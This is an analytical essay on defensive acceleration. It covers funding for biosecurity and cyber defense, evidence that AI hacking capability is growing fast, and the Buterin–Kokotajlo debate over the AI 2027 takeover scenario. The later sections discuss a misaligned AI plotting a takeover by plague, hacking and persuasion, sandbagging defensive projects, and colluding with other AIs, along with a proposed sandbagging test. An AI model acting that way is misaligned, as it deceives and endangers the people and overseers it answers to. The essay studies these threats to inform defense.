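Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, is one of the main funders of work on AI risk and pandemics. Its public grants database is a good model for reporting inputs. The biosecurity grants it made as Open Philanthropy are listed individually with their recipients, and range from $30,000 for research on food production to $2.3 million for a drug project aimed at the body's own antiviral signals. They include $570,000 for a pathogen early-warning project at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and about $1.4 million over three years for SecureBio's research on advanced biotechnology. The descriptions explain why each grant seemed worth supporting, but readers have to ask SecureBio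 whether the early-warning project works.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents came to breach Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The investigation is a useful output of the grant because people outside the company learn what went wrong, but it would become a defense once someone changed a system because of it.

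The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more money than any of the others. It had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and about $167 billion at the end, nearly all of it a stake in the company, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times on the tax filing. It gave away about $41 million that year, almost none of it for defensive technology. According to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, $40.5 million of that went to 208 American community groups as unrestricted grants.

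The OpenAI Foundation began its defensive work in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the foundation had pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year, spread across medicine, jobs, community programs and what it calls AI resilience. In June, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to the foundation, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalizing over $130 million in resilience grants. These cover biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only the first two match Buterin's categories, and Zaremba doesn't say how the money is divided among the four areas. In cybersecurity, the foundation sensibly plans to help important organizations that can't buy AI-powered protection for themselves, as large companies can.

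*OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a short Chinese news item from TMTPost, reports that by early December the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. News stories usually cover pledges, but a funder must then approve and pay the grants, and recipients must hire people and buy equipment. The foundation is very unlikely to have results yet from money it paid out this year. In the autumn, it was still directing visitors who wanted the latest on resilience to Zaremba's June essay.

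OpenAI the company made a separate commitment of the same size in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September 2026. It promised $1 billion to help defenders of essential services through training, technical support, partnerships and subsidized access to its Daybreak cybersecurity models. A subsidy on a company's own product is hard to value. If a company gives away a product that it sells for $100 and that costs $20 to provide (invented figures), it can report the subsidy as either amount, and the defender gets the same benefit. The useful measures are how many water utilities and hospitals use the models and whether they fix flaws sooner as a result.

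| Funder or builder | Sum | Projects | Result reported | Kind of measure | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balvi and Kanro | Over $400 million on Gitcoin's map; Balvi started with $100 million | Two grantees named on the map | No review apparent | Input | None apparent |
| Gitcoin, Optimism and Octant | Over $150 million | Seven rounds at Optimism alone | Measuring outcomes still an open problem | Input | None apparent |
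| Entrepreneur First | Microsoft cloud credits; no total apparent | One small group of founders in 2024 | No review apparent | Input | Sales, in principle |
| Coefficient Giving | $36 million to Redwood; biosecurity grants from $30,000 to $2.3 million | Itemized in a database | Redwood's investigation of a breach | Input and one output | Press coverage of the Redwood grant |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | About $41 million | Over 200 organizations, nearly all community groups | Not defensive work | Input | Tax filing |
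| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million as of June 2026 | Four areas | Too early | Input | None apparent |
| OpenAI, Daybreak | $1 billion, partly in subsidized access | One program | Too early | Input | None apparent |

### Setting the sums against spending on AI

Defensive projects have far less money than AI itself. Claw Times (2026), relaying CNBC, puts OpenAI's funding round at $120 billion, which is the best figure at hand for frontier AI, though it measures money raised rather than spent. The cash in the table that is at least nominally for defense comes to roughly $570 million, counting $400 million for Buterin's funds, Balvi and Kanro, but not the Ethereum grants or Daybreak. That is about one dollar for every $210 OpenAI raised. The ratio falls to about one in 440 if Balvi and Kanro have given out only $100 million, and rises to one in 70 if Daybreak and all the Ethereum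 grants count at face value. Reasonable people could make these choices either way, and all three ratios leave out most of what Coefficient Giving has spent.

The comparison has a deeper problem. Garfinkel and Dafoe's measure depends on how much a defender spends and the least an attacker can spend and still succeed, and OpenAI's capital is neither. A criminal who uses a chatbot or downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may run) doesn't pay for the training, so an attack may cost a few dollars even though the developer spent billions. Defenders also benefit without paying for the training. The AI systems that now search for flaws in browsers came out of the developers' investment, but no total for defensive philanthropy includes them, government vaccine budgets, or what banks spend on security.

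The same money also buys very different amounts of protection, depending on the project. In a hypothetical example, $1 million might put $200 air filters in 5,000 classrooms, or pay a small team to remove one class of bug from software that a billion people use. Readers can't tell from the total or the ratio which of these a funder chose.

$570 million is about seven cents for each person alive. That can pay for a lot of research and prototypes, but it could never fit out the world's buildings or replace the old computers in its hospitals. If d/acc defenses are going to reach most of the people who need them, governments, companies or ordinary buyers will have to pay, and philanthropy's job is to make the products good and cheap enough that they do. The most informative result a funder could report would therefore be when those buyers started paying.

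Defensive philanthropy is also becoming dependent on the AI boom. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost entirely OpenAI equity. Stan reports that the next wave of safety money, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies listing on the stock market. Funding for defense would grow with the industry, but the money arrives after the capability, because a company has to become valuable before its shareholders can give that value away. A crash in AI stocks would also cut defensive budgets without affecting the models that attackers already have.

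### Who checks the results

Funders have published few assessments of their own results, so the reasonable general concern that they emphasize successes over failures applies only loosely here. Readers are more likely to be misled by mistaking a large amount of funding for an achievement.

Outsiders can check how much funders give. The OpenAI Foundation says it gave $40.5 million to 208 groups in 2025, which is consistent with the roughly $41 million to over 200 organizations in its tax filing. American charities have to file such returns, which somewhat limits how far a funder can exaggerate its grants, but no comparable rule requires anyone to report whether the grants worked. No independent evaluation of results seems to be public for Balvi, Entrepreneur First or the foundation's resilience program, so the objection remains untested on results, where it matters most.

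Failing that, the next best evidence is statements that cut against the speaker's interest in advertising progress. Owocki says physical defenses lag, Gitcoin says the field cannot yet evaluate itself properly, and the Ethereum researchers say the same of the schemes they work on. SecureBio, which is building an early-warning system for new pathogens, writes that the world will "soon need" strong defenses that don't rely on any single company's safeguards. It expects that AI's real-world abilities in biology could grow quickly, as they have in cybersecurity. But grant-seekers also have a motive to say that the problem is urgent and underfunded, so these remarks are better evidence that measurement is poor than of how far behind defense is.

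Independence is harder to maintain when the funder is tied to a company whose products create some of the risk. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported that leaders of other nonprofits were worried about the OpenAI Foundation's independence and accountability. The foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million for its detection work, about thirty times the early-warning grant from Open Philanthropy. Another SecureBio division tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risk. SecureBio says it told the foundation that the grant would not influence what it says about any company's models, and that the foundation agreed. There is no reason to doubt its sincerity, but an organization that hopes for another grant of that size has a reason to soften its criticism. Outsiders will have to judge by comparing its evaluations of OpenAI's models with its evaluations of other companies' models.

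Zaremba's own history of electricity describes a better arrangement, independent testing. After early wiring had killed workers and bystanders, he writes, societies made electricity safe partly through independent bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories, which could refuse to approve a product regardless of who made it. Independent testers could check grant-funded defensive projects in a similar way, with fairly simple studies. SecureBio says it is building a three-day early warning, and an outside laboratory could test that figure by adding harmless genetic material to samples and timing the alarm. For Daybreak, an auditor could choose a hundred participating hospitals and a hundred similar ones on the waiting list, and compare how long known flaws stay open in each group. Funders would find it much harder to hide a failure if they published the study design before the results came in.

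## The argument that offense has grown faster

Critics argue that AI has strengthened attackers more than defenders since 2023. They start by noting that the funders' lists of grants and prototypes leave out what attackers have gained over the same years. Most of these critics write about computer security, where both sides already use AI heavily, and they focus on people who misuse AI, not on AI that acts against its makers' wishes.

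These critics generally accept that AI helps defenders, but they think the help arrives more slowly and reaches fewer people. AI makes attacks cheap to attempt, so an attacker can try thousands of targets until one attempt succeeds. A defender can buy the same AI but must then make it work with one organization's particular systems and get permission to change them.

### Attackers retry, defenders ask permission

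*Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026), by Casey Ellis, who works in the security industry, argues that attackers can adopt new tools as fast as computing power and imagination allow, and can simply try again when an attack fails. Defenders have to get the same tools through procurement, compliance reviews, the board, and change control, the process for approving changes to live systems. Their mistakes also have worse consequences. A bad patch can stop the payroll, and a clumsy attempt to contain an intruder can take down a hospital. So a large company won't let an AI agent rewrite its firewall rules unsupervised, while an attacker can run the same agent in the same network without asking anyone.

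Ellis imagines an automated system that launches a thousand pieces of attack code, of which 997 fail, but the three that work are enough for the attacker. More attempts can offset better defenses. If defenders halve the success rate from 0.3% to 0.15%, the attacker can launch 2,000 and again expect three successes, and AI has made the extra thousand cheap. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* similarly argues that as the price of a successful break-in falls, attempts are likely to multiply, and the defender's staff have to look at every alert, including the false ones.

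The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, thinks AI speeds up both attack and defense but doesn't help them equally, because an attacker needs to find only one working way in, while the defender is responsible for every system, account and outside dependency the organization has.

Ellis concludes that "defense isn't going to catch up", but he limits this to current trends, tools and policies. Some of his best examples are older than modern AI. He describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software depends on it, and Chinese hacking groups that remain in forgotten routers and in systems whose makers went out of business years ago. These examples are good evidence that defense is slow but weaker evidence that AI has widened the gap, and he doesn't measure how much it has.

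In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, the security specialists Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue that an AI hacker can be useful without being better than the best people, as long as it is ahead in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. It also reduces the skill needed, which gives average criminals abilities that used to be rare. They cite a criminal who used Anthropic's model Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal, decide how much money to demand and write the extortion emails. They warn that attack capabilities "could accelerate beyond our individual and collective capability to handle".

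They are less pessimistic about the long run. They sketch four phases in which AI first helps researchers find flaws, then becomes a routine service, then repairs software before release, and finally lets organizations patch running programs without waiting for the vendor. They call all of this speculation, and the last phase would still have to get past Ellis's committees, because somebody has to answer for a patch the vendor never approved. Daniel Miessler, whose forecast appears in Schneier on Security's *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, expects attackers to lead for three to five years, and for much longer against weaker teams. After that he expects defenders to win because they know their own systems better than any outsider. Buterin similarly sees AI bug-finding as a severe but temporary problem. People who expect defense to win eventually may therefore agree with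 those who say it is losing now about the next few years.

### Who gets the protection

*The Dual-Use Gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, is about how unevenly defense spreads. The writer accepts that AI helps defenders read unfamiliar code and write patches, and that it has found many flaws for Mozilla. But the writer argues that equal gains don't cancel out, because if attackers and defenders both become ten times better, everything moves faster, and a missed flaw or a stolen password does more damage before anyone reacts.

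The writer then asks who "us" is when people say that good AI will defend us. A leading AI company can hire incident responders and use its own best models without limit. A three-person start-up, a school, or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software can't. The writer sums this up by saying that offense "scales across weak targets", while defense "has to work in each specific messy environment."

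The same facts can support opposite verdicts, depending on whether break-ins are weighted by money or counted by organization. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 large organizations hold 90% of the money at risk and 80 small ones hold the rest, and that a serious break-in hits 5% of each group every year. AI then cuts the rate to 2% for the large organizations and doubles it to 10% for the small ones. The rate weighted by money falls from 5% to 2.8%, while the share of organizations hit rises from 5% to 8.4%. An insurer could truthfully report that security is improving in a year when most organizations become less safe. The count by organization should matter more for d/acc, because the program is meant to provide protection that doesn't depend on being large.

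Many small targets have also been safe only because nobody bothered to attack them. Suppose a criminal has a one in ten chance of getting $10,000 from a dental practice, so an attempt is worth $1,000. If an attempt takes $2,000 of a skilled hacker's time, the practice is safe however bad its passwords are. If AI cuts that cost to $100, the practice becomes worth attacking, though its security hasn't changed. For a practice with a $1,000 security budget, Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio of defender's to attacker's spending would rise from 0.5 to 10. The same applies to home routers, old email servers and anything else that wasn't worth the effort to attack.

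I deliberately left one assumption there open to challenge. The criminal also has to collect the money, and AI may not make that twenty times cheaper.

### How fast the attacking side is improving

The most careful growth figure comes from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI tracks the length of hacking task that the best models can complete on their own. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, which it timed for over a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. It then calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

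In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. Similar measurements of general software work by the research nonprofit METR imply 4.2 months, which makes it less likely that AISI's figure is an artifact of its test. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that the test could barely measure them. The test has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. So 4.7 months is the latest firm estimate, and AISI said it was unclear whether a faster trend had begun.

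Since then the evidence has come from harder tests that a model either passes or fails. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

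These costs matter more to the critics' case than task lengths do, because they are close to what Garfinkel and Dafoe put on the attacker's side of the ratio. The price of the same break-in fell by about 60% from one model version to the next, and it is not far from the $100 in the dental example, though the target was much harder.

The result has limits because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, which would hinder a criminal using the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The five-hour break-in is much less impressive if a security team would have noticed it in the first hour, though many real organizations have nobody watching at night. Without waiting for a test against live defenders, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre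 warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### What grows while a defense waits

These growth rates matter for defense because defenses take time to deploy. If offensive capability doubles every D months and a defense takes L months to reach the people who need it, offensive capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in the meantime. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a hospital group that takes 12 months to install a new security system would face attackers with 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9, times the capability they had when it signed the contract.

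| Time to deploy (L) | Growth if D = 8 months | Growth if D = 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 36 months | 23 times | about 200 times |

The Cloud Security Alliance thinks attackers may adapt in days or weeks while defenders often need months, so the first two rows are realistic for ordinary security products. The last row is closer to the time it takes to replace old machinery, although a 4.7-month doubling can't be relied on to continue for three years.

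Defenders who take a year fall more than twice as far behind in the right-hand column as in the middle one, though they are no slower. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin described the general version of this for rival AI systems. If everyone's AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth itself speeds up, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. AISI's revision from eight months to 4.7 months is some evidence that growth is speeding up.

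The formula favors the critics' argument in one respect, because it assumes attackers adopt every new model immediately. Defenders can use the same models, so the gap in capability depends on the difference between the two sides' delays. If defenders take 12 months and attackers take two weeks, attackers have about 5.5 times the defenders' capability. If safeguards or cost delay attackers by six months while defenders still take 12, the ratio falls to 2.4. If attackers take 12 months and defenders take six, defenders have 2.4 times the attackers' capability. This is why who gets access to the strongest models, and when, matters so much to both sides.

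### From capability to harm

AISI measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, so a sixfold increase does not mean six times as much harm. If a break-in takes an expert eight hours, a model limited to four-hour tasks is useless for it, and a model that can handle 16-hour tasks is no better than one that can handle eight-hour tasks, except perhaps in reliability and price. Harm can therefore stay flat while task length doubles several times, and then rise sharply.

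Some defenses also lose effectiveness faster than others. Software that recognizes known attacks gets worse as attackers improve. Removing a vulnerable service from the internet works just as well against a model six times stronger, and so does a correct proof that a program has no flaw of a particular kind. A lasting defense that is slow to deploy may be worth more than a quick one that needs replacing every few months. The 2^(L/D) formula measures how exposed people are before a defense is deployed, and has little to do with how well the defense works afterward.

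The other steps of a crime can also limit attackers. If breaking in is 20% of the work of a ransom operation, and negotiating and laundering the money are the other 80%, then eliminating the work of breaking in lets a gang run at most 25% more operations with the same effort. The criminal who had Claude set the ransom and write the emails shows that AI can reduce some of the other work too, though perhaps not the laundering.

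Critics often cite the FBI's totals for reported online crime as a sign that harm is already rising. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports a 2025 total of $20.877 billion, up 26% in a year. Losses grew far more slowly than AISI's task length, which rose almost threefold over 12 months on its slower estimate and nearly sixfold on its faster one. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, puts reported losses at $1 billion in 2015. Growth therefore averaged about 35% a year over the decade, and 2025 was below average. The total doesn't show that AI had transformed online crime by then.

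The total is a poor test, though. Fraud, which often involves no hacking, made up 85% of it. The total includes only reported losses, and it ends before the models that broke AISI's trend in 2026 were available. Figures for that year are not out yet.

For 2025 the FBI also counted AI-linked losses separately for the first time. PPC Land reports $893 million across 22,364 complaints. That is about 4% of all losses from about 2% of complaints, or roughly $40,000 per complaint compared with an overall average near $21,000. AI may make fraud more lucrative, or criminals may use it mostly on richer victims. Victims can't always tell whether AI was involved, so the true share could be much higher. A second year of this count would be more useful than another decade of overall totals.

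### Whether strong defenses can make up for weak ones

One commenter on *The Dual-Use Gap* thinks offense has an almost inherent advantage. A complicated thing can be broken in far more ways than it can work, so destroying is easier than building, and the imbalance grows with complexity. A bent hammer can still drive nails, for example, while a slightly damaged computer chip is useless. But a large imbalance in numbers doesn't always favor the attacker. Encryption has vastly more wrong keys than right ones, which protects the defender. The number of broken states matters less than how hard it is to reach one, and that varies by domain.

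Buterin's reply to the general argument depends on this variation. In the same interview, he argued that one domain favoring offense is not a failure by itself, because domains that favor defense can compensate. He noted that cannons made castles obsolete, but that it isn't clear physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

A reader objected on a forum that strong computer security does nothing to stop a pathogen, and strong biological defense does nothing to stop a hacker. The objection is right when attackers can choose which defense to face. If one defense fails 90% of the time and another fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, an attacker who has to get past both succeeds 9% of the time. An attacker who can pick either one succeeds 90% of the time. A thief who steals a bank password still has to move the money past the bank's fraud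 checks, so strong fraud checks compensate for weak password security. Somebody who wants to kill many people can ignore well-defended computers and work on a biological virus.

Buterin's reply is stronger as a claim about politics, as in his Swiss example, because a country's survival may depend more on the overall difficulty of conquering it than on any single weapon. The reply doesn't help much with a catastrophe that can happen through just one undefended route.

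The same reader also pointed out that physical war hugely favors attackers if nuclear weapons are counted. Countries have mostly lived with that by threatening retaliation rather than by being able to stop missiles. The threat works only against an attacker who can be identified and has something to lose. Governments with cities usually meet that condition, but a small group that releases a pathogen anonymously might not.

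## The argument that defenses will come too late or from the wrong AI

Most critics who compare attackers with defenders have human criminals in mind, but AI safety researchers worry more about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. They doubt that d/acc can protect anyone from it, because the defenses may not be ready when such an AI arrives, and if they are ready, the same AI may have built them.

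Of the complaints that followed his 2023 essay, Buterin found the one about time most compelling. In *d/acc: one year later*, he says roughly that people could build everything on his list if strong AI were half a century away, but they may have only about six years before superintelligence. At the pace air filters have spread, six more years would change little.

Buterin's immediate answer was liability and a soft pause on computing power, both of which he called stopgaps. He also named three ways an AI could take over the world: hacking our computers, creating a super-plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. Cyber, biological and information defense each block one of these routes. Six months later he used the same three routes to answer a much more detailed takeover story.

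### A story in which only one side gets stronger

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI by 2027. In one ending, the United States slows down to make its AI trustworthy and things go well, and in the other, it races China until a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030.

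According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario's lead author, Kokotajlo, had already moved his median date for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, to 2028 before publication. He still thought 2027 was the single most likely year.

Buterin replied on 10 July with *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but he sets aside that disagreement and the question of whether superintelligent AI is dangerous by default. He objects to the story's internal logic. Even in the bad ending, people have cures for cancer and aging by 2029 and can copy their minds onto computers, yet in 2030 they are as easy to infect as they are today. The leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same, and Buterin asks what would happen if both sides got stronger.

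Buterin starts with the plague. In the story, Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities, lets them infect nearly everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Buterin thinks three protections could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, telling infected people immediately so that they stay home might cut it threefold, and a simple boost to the airways' immune defenses might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, which he says would stop even measles.

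Multiplying the reductions assumes that each protection reaches nearly everyone. Suppose cleaner air covers only the places where half of transmission happens. Then 62.5% of transmission remains (0.5 + 0.5/4), so cleaner air cuts transmission 1.6-fold instead of fourfold, and the combined reduction falls from 18-fold to about 7-fold. A disease in which each person infects 15 others would die out with the 18-fold reduction, but with the 7-fold reduction each person would still infect about two.

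Buterin also hopes for devices that read the genes of whatever is in the air. PCR, the lab test used for Covid, can find only sequences that people already know to look for. Newer methods could detect an unfamiliar virus, making it hard for one to spread worldwide unnoticed. Buterin argues that AI could install all this within four years, because if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings. Most of the later argument is about whether there would be a second-strongest AI on our side.

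He admits that these protections don't cover mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that our immune systems might fail to recognize. He also doesn't expect people to come through a biological war with AI in good shape. He argues only that a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking, because it has a lot to lose. But such an AI would also have a strong motive to stop people from building the defenses.

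### Hacking and persuasion

Buterin lists three conditions for these countermeasures to work. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's or city's defenses at once. It must also not control public opinion so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition could hold or fail, depending on whether governments choose local and open systems or all hand the job to one contractor. He spends more time on hacking and persuasion because pessimists tend to think defending against either is hopeless.

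On hacking, he repeats his 2024 argument that defenders win in the end if their bug-finders are as good as the attackers'. His new evidence is a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey by an AI research tool. The trend assumes top-quality security practice, so it describes the best code in the world and is weak evidence about the code most hospitals run.

Buterin expects bugs to survive for two reasons. Developers will keep spending some of their gains on more features instead of more security, and people often can't say precisely what they want a program to do. He thinks neither reason applies to questions such as whether an attacker can take control of a life-support system. He probably dismisses the second reason too quickly. By his own account in 2026, formally verified software has failed because somebody forgot to specify an important property, and the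 same could happen with a life-support system, which has many properties to specify.

*AI 2027* describes 100 million superintelligent AI copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin also argues that if all of them together can't write code without such flaws, superintelligence is much less powerful than *AI 2027* claims. That is a good reason to think very secure code is possible in the scenario's world. But those copies work for OpenBrain, and the argument doesn't explain why they would secure anyone else's computers.

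Buterin wants a less uniform media landscape and AI that runs on people's own devices and is loyal to them, so that they can resist persuasion. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on the user's phone, is an early pilot. He imagines a superintelligent persuader facing a person who has the help of a slightly less superintelligent analyzer. He concedes that getting such a tool to everyone in time would be very difficult, but the scenario's important decisions all fall within about one election cycle, so protecting the politicians, officials and engineers who make them might be enough. Many of these people already consult several AIs.

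### Who would build the defenses

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) copied Buterin's essay to LessWrong the next day and commented on individual passages. He sees no contradiction in the story. Wonderful technologies appear in 2028 and 2029, but nearly all come from the AIs of OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which he imagines have by then absorbed or squashed their competitors. Buterin's second-strongest AI exists, but it isn't on our side. The same is true of the analyzer meant to protect a president from manipulation. DeepCent raced as hard as OpenBrain did, so its AI is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese analyzer anyway.

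An AI in this position could fund and publicize many d/acc projects while neglecting only the few that would stop a takeover. Academics or small companies might eventually work out how to build a loyal AI, but OpenBrain's AI could slow them down with regulation and distractions.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point under Kokotajlo's post. In the scenario, the defensive technologies would all come from AI, and the best AIs are all in one coalition. If a defense were a serious obstacle to the coalition, its AIs could fail to produce it or produce a bad version. Demski thinks Buterin's argument needs a world with many more independent powers. He isn't sure that more companies would be enough, because even hundreds of them would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

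On this view, the key question is whether the companies' AIs fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 30% chance of ending up with a trustworthy AI. With five independent companies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If they all succeed or fail together because they use the same methods, the chance is 30%, however many companies there are.

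Tom Davidson, who models how fast AI might improve, was less sure that an AI could neglect the important defenses unnoticed. He suggested a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenBrain could ask Agent-1, one of its earlier models, for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that Agent-1 missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the model to stop holding back.

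Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to the real OpenAI. Many people would like to keep a company's executives and a president from using AI to gain unaccountable power. Outside experts could list the ten best reforms for preventing this, and OpenAI is quite possibly carrying out none of them. Hardly anyone concludes that OpenAI is evil, because people don't agree that it obviously should adopt those reforms. He expects OpenBrain's employees to be just as unable to tell an AI with different priorities from a hostile one.

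Lukas Finnveden, another AI risk researcher, thought the analogy understated the employees' power. He thought they have about as much influence over their AI as the US government and all of civil society together would have over OpenAI, and that pressure on that scale would work. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company where everyone backs d/acc and distrusts the AI, but he had imagined one where the leaders trust it and a few junior staff are worried. Davidson agreed that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make the effort.

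This part of the argument therefore depended on what the company's leaders believe, which has little to do with technology. Davidson's test also works for only a limited time, which neither of them mentions. Human experts can catch an AI leaving out ideas they could have had themselves, but once the AI is far ahead of them, it can leave out other ideas without their noticing. If progress is slow, the company has years to run the test and learn from it, but if progress is very fast, it may have a few months.

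### What a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could stop any particular attack, including a plague, and that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. But he doesn't expect such a rival to be close behind. AI progress in the scenario is so fast that he thinks a trustworthy AI six months behind would probably lose. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But making an AI trustworthy takes extra time, which researchers call an "alignment tax", and he expects it to exceed three months.

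Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine because rolling out physical infrastructure takes years, and so does an AI takeover. The scenario gives him some support. Consensus-1 waits until 2030 because, as Astral Codex Ten explains, an AI can't safely turn on people until it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Before then, it would need people to run the power stations.

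If the misaligned AI needs 36 months to build that economy, and defenders need 24 months to protect most buildings but start six months late, they finish at month 30, six months early. If the AI needs only 24 months, the defenders finish six months too late. A six-month delay changes the outcome only when the two timetables are close.

Kokotajlo worries about what happens in the meantime, because a lead in calendar time understates a lead in ability when progress is accelerating. If AI makes research ten times faster, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the old pace. That might be enough for the leader to find an attack nobody has prepared for, or a way to undermine the preparations. Davidson's argument is strongest for filters and factories, and Kokotajlo's for hacking, persuasion and research, which don't require waiting for physical goods to be delivered.

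Buterin and Kokotajlo also have different ideas of success. Buterin would be satisfied if local defenses prevented a clean annihilation, and Kokotajlo agrees that they might. But Kokotajlo argues that a power grid no superintelligence can hack would do France little good if it then had to fight an army of robots and drones built in the world's two largest economies. Finnveden points out that the American government might buy military AI from several companies, so that different units ran on different systems. He thinks this is worth pushing for but fears that several misaligned AIs would cooperate and share what they gained.

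Davidson wondered why untrustworthy AIs would cooperate with each other instead of with people. Only one of them would have to inform on the rest, and people could offer it a reward. Human governments have courts and contracts that make their promises believable, while an AI that is plotting a coup has already shown that it breaks rules. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought people could never check or enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray people as soon as they stopped being useful to it. Finnveden likes the idea of offering deals but thinks it less than 50% likely that people would offer an AI a large share of the world's future resources, even if that would save them. Having more AI companies therefore helps only if at least one of their AIs is trustworthy, or if people can turn untrustworthy ones against each other.

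### Why nobody built the defense beforehand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for over two decades, commented without having read Buterin's essay. He addressed anyone who hopes that gradual progress will keep defensive AI ahead of destructive AI. Some people have become delusional during long conversations with chatbots, a problem often called AI-induced psychosis. Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks them out of it, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that governments hadn't shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even after Covid.

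His argument doesn't depend on how many companies lead the field or on AI suddenly becoming much faster. Several companies were already building capable chatbots, and none was trying to harm its users. The defense was missing because nobody had enough incentive to build it in time. This is the deployment problem at an earlier stage, since air filters already exist and this defense had yet to be built.

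AI-induced psychosis is only one example, and few people saw it coming, so it can't show that defenses always come late. Buterin can reply that scams and break-ins create paying customers for protection, and that his liability proposal would give owners of computers and laboratories a reason to act early. But many defenses do follow the first wave of harm. That is tolerable with spam, because people can install a filter after the first thousand messages, but after a successful AI takeover it would be too late to add defenses.

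### What they conceded, and the scenario Buterin didn't write

Kokotajlo and Buterin agreed on more than the argument suggests. Kokotajlo granted that real events would probably be much less clean than the ending of *AI 2027*, which was kept short and simple. There could be a war instead of a sudden massacre, though he still thought people would be losing it. He agreed that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology, and that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if defense is possible. He also shares Buterin's worry about the idea that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is on our side. He would prefer international regulation of AI development, with a body that holds power only in the way the UN Security Council does.

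Buterin ended his essay with a list of policies that follow from his argument. Kokotajlo thought he might disagree with only one, the preference for defenses that "armor the sheep" over defenses that "hunt down all the wolves". Buterin prefers armor because a powerful AI could take over a system of universal surveillance and use it to attack. Kokotajlo also prefers armor where it is available, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He thinks superintelligence is a similar case, in which the most powerful AIs have to be trustworthy whatever the weaker ones are like.

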